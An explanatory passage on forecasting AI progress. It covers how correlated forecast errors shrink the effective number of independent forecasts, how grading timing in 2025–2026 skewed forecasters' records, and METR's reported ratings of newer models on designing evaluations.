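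We can put a rough number on this. If n forecasts have errors of equal size, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With six forecasts and a correlation of 0.7, this comes to 1.3. Even an unlimited number of such forecasts would be worth only 1/0.7, or 1.4. The value of 0.7 is a guess, and nobody has enough completed forecasts to estimate it.

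Most forecasts checked in the summer of 2025 seemed to overestimate the pace of progress, while most of those checked in 2026 seemed to underestimate it. This was mainly because growth was unexpectedly moderate in 2025, followed by a surprise surge in early 2026. A forecaster's record could therefore look good or bad simply because of the month it was graded.

Independent evidence would have to come from abilities that do not depend on the same training methods. One candidate in METR's November update is the ability to design new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal grades are too few to extrapolate from, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that are hard to check automatically to remain difficult to establish.
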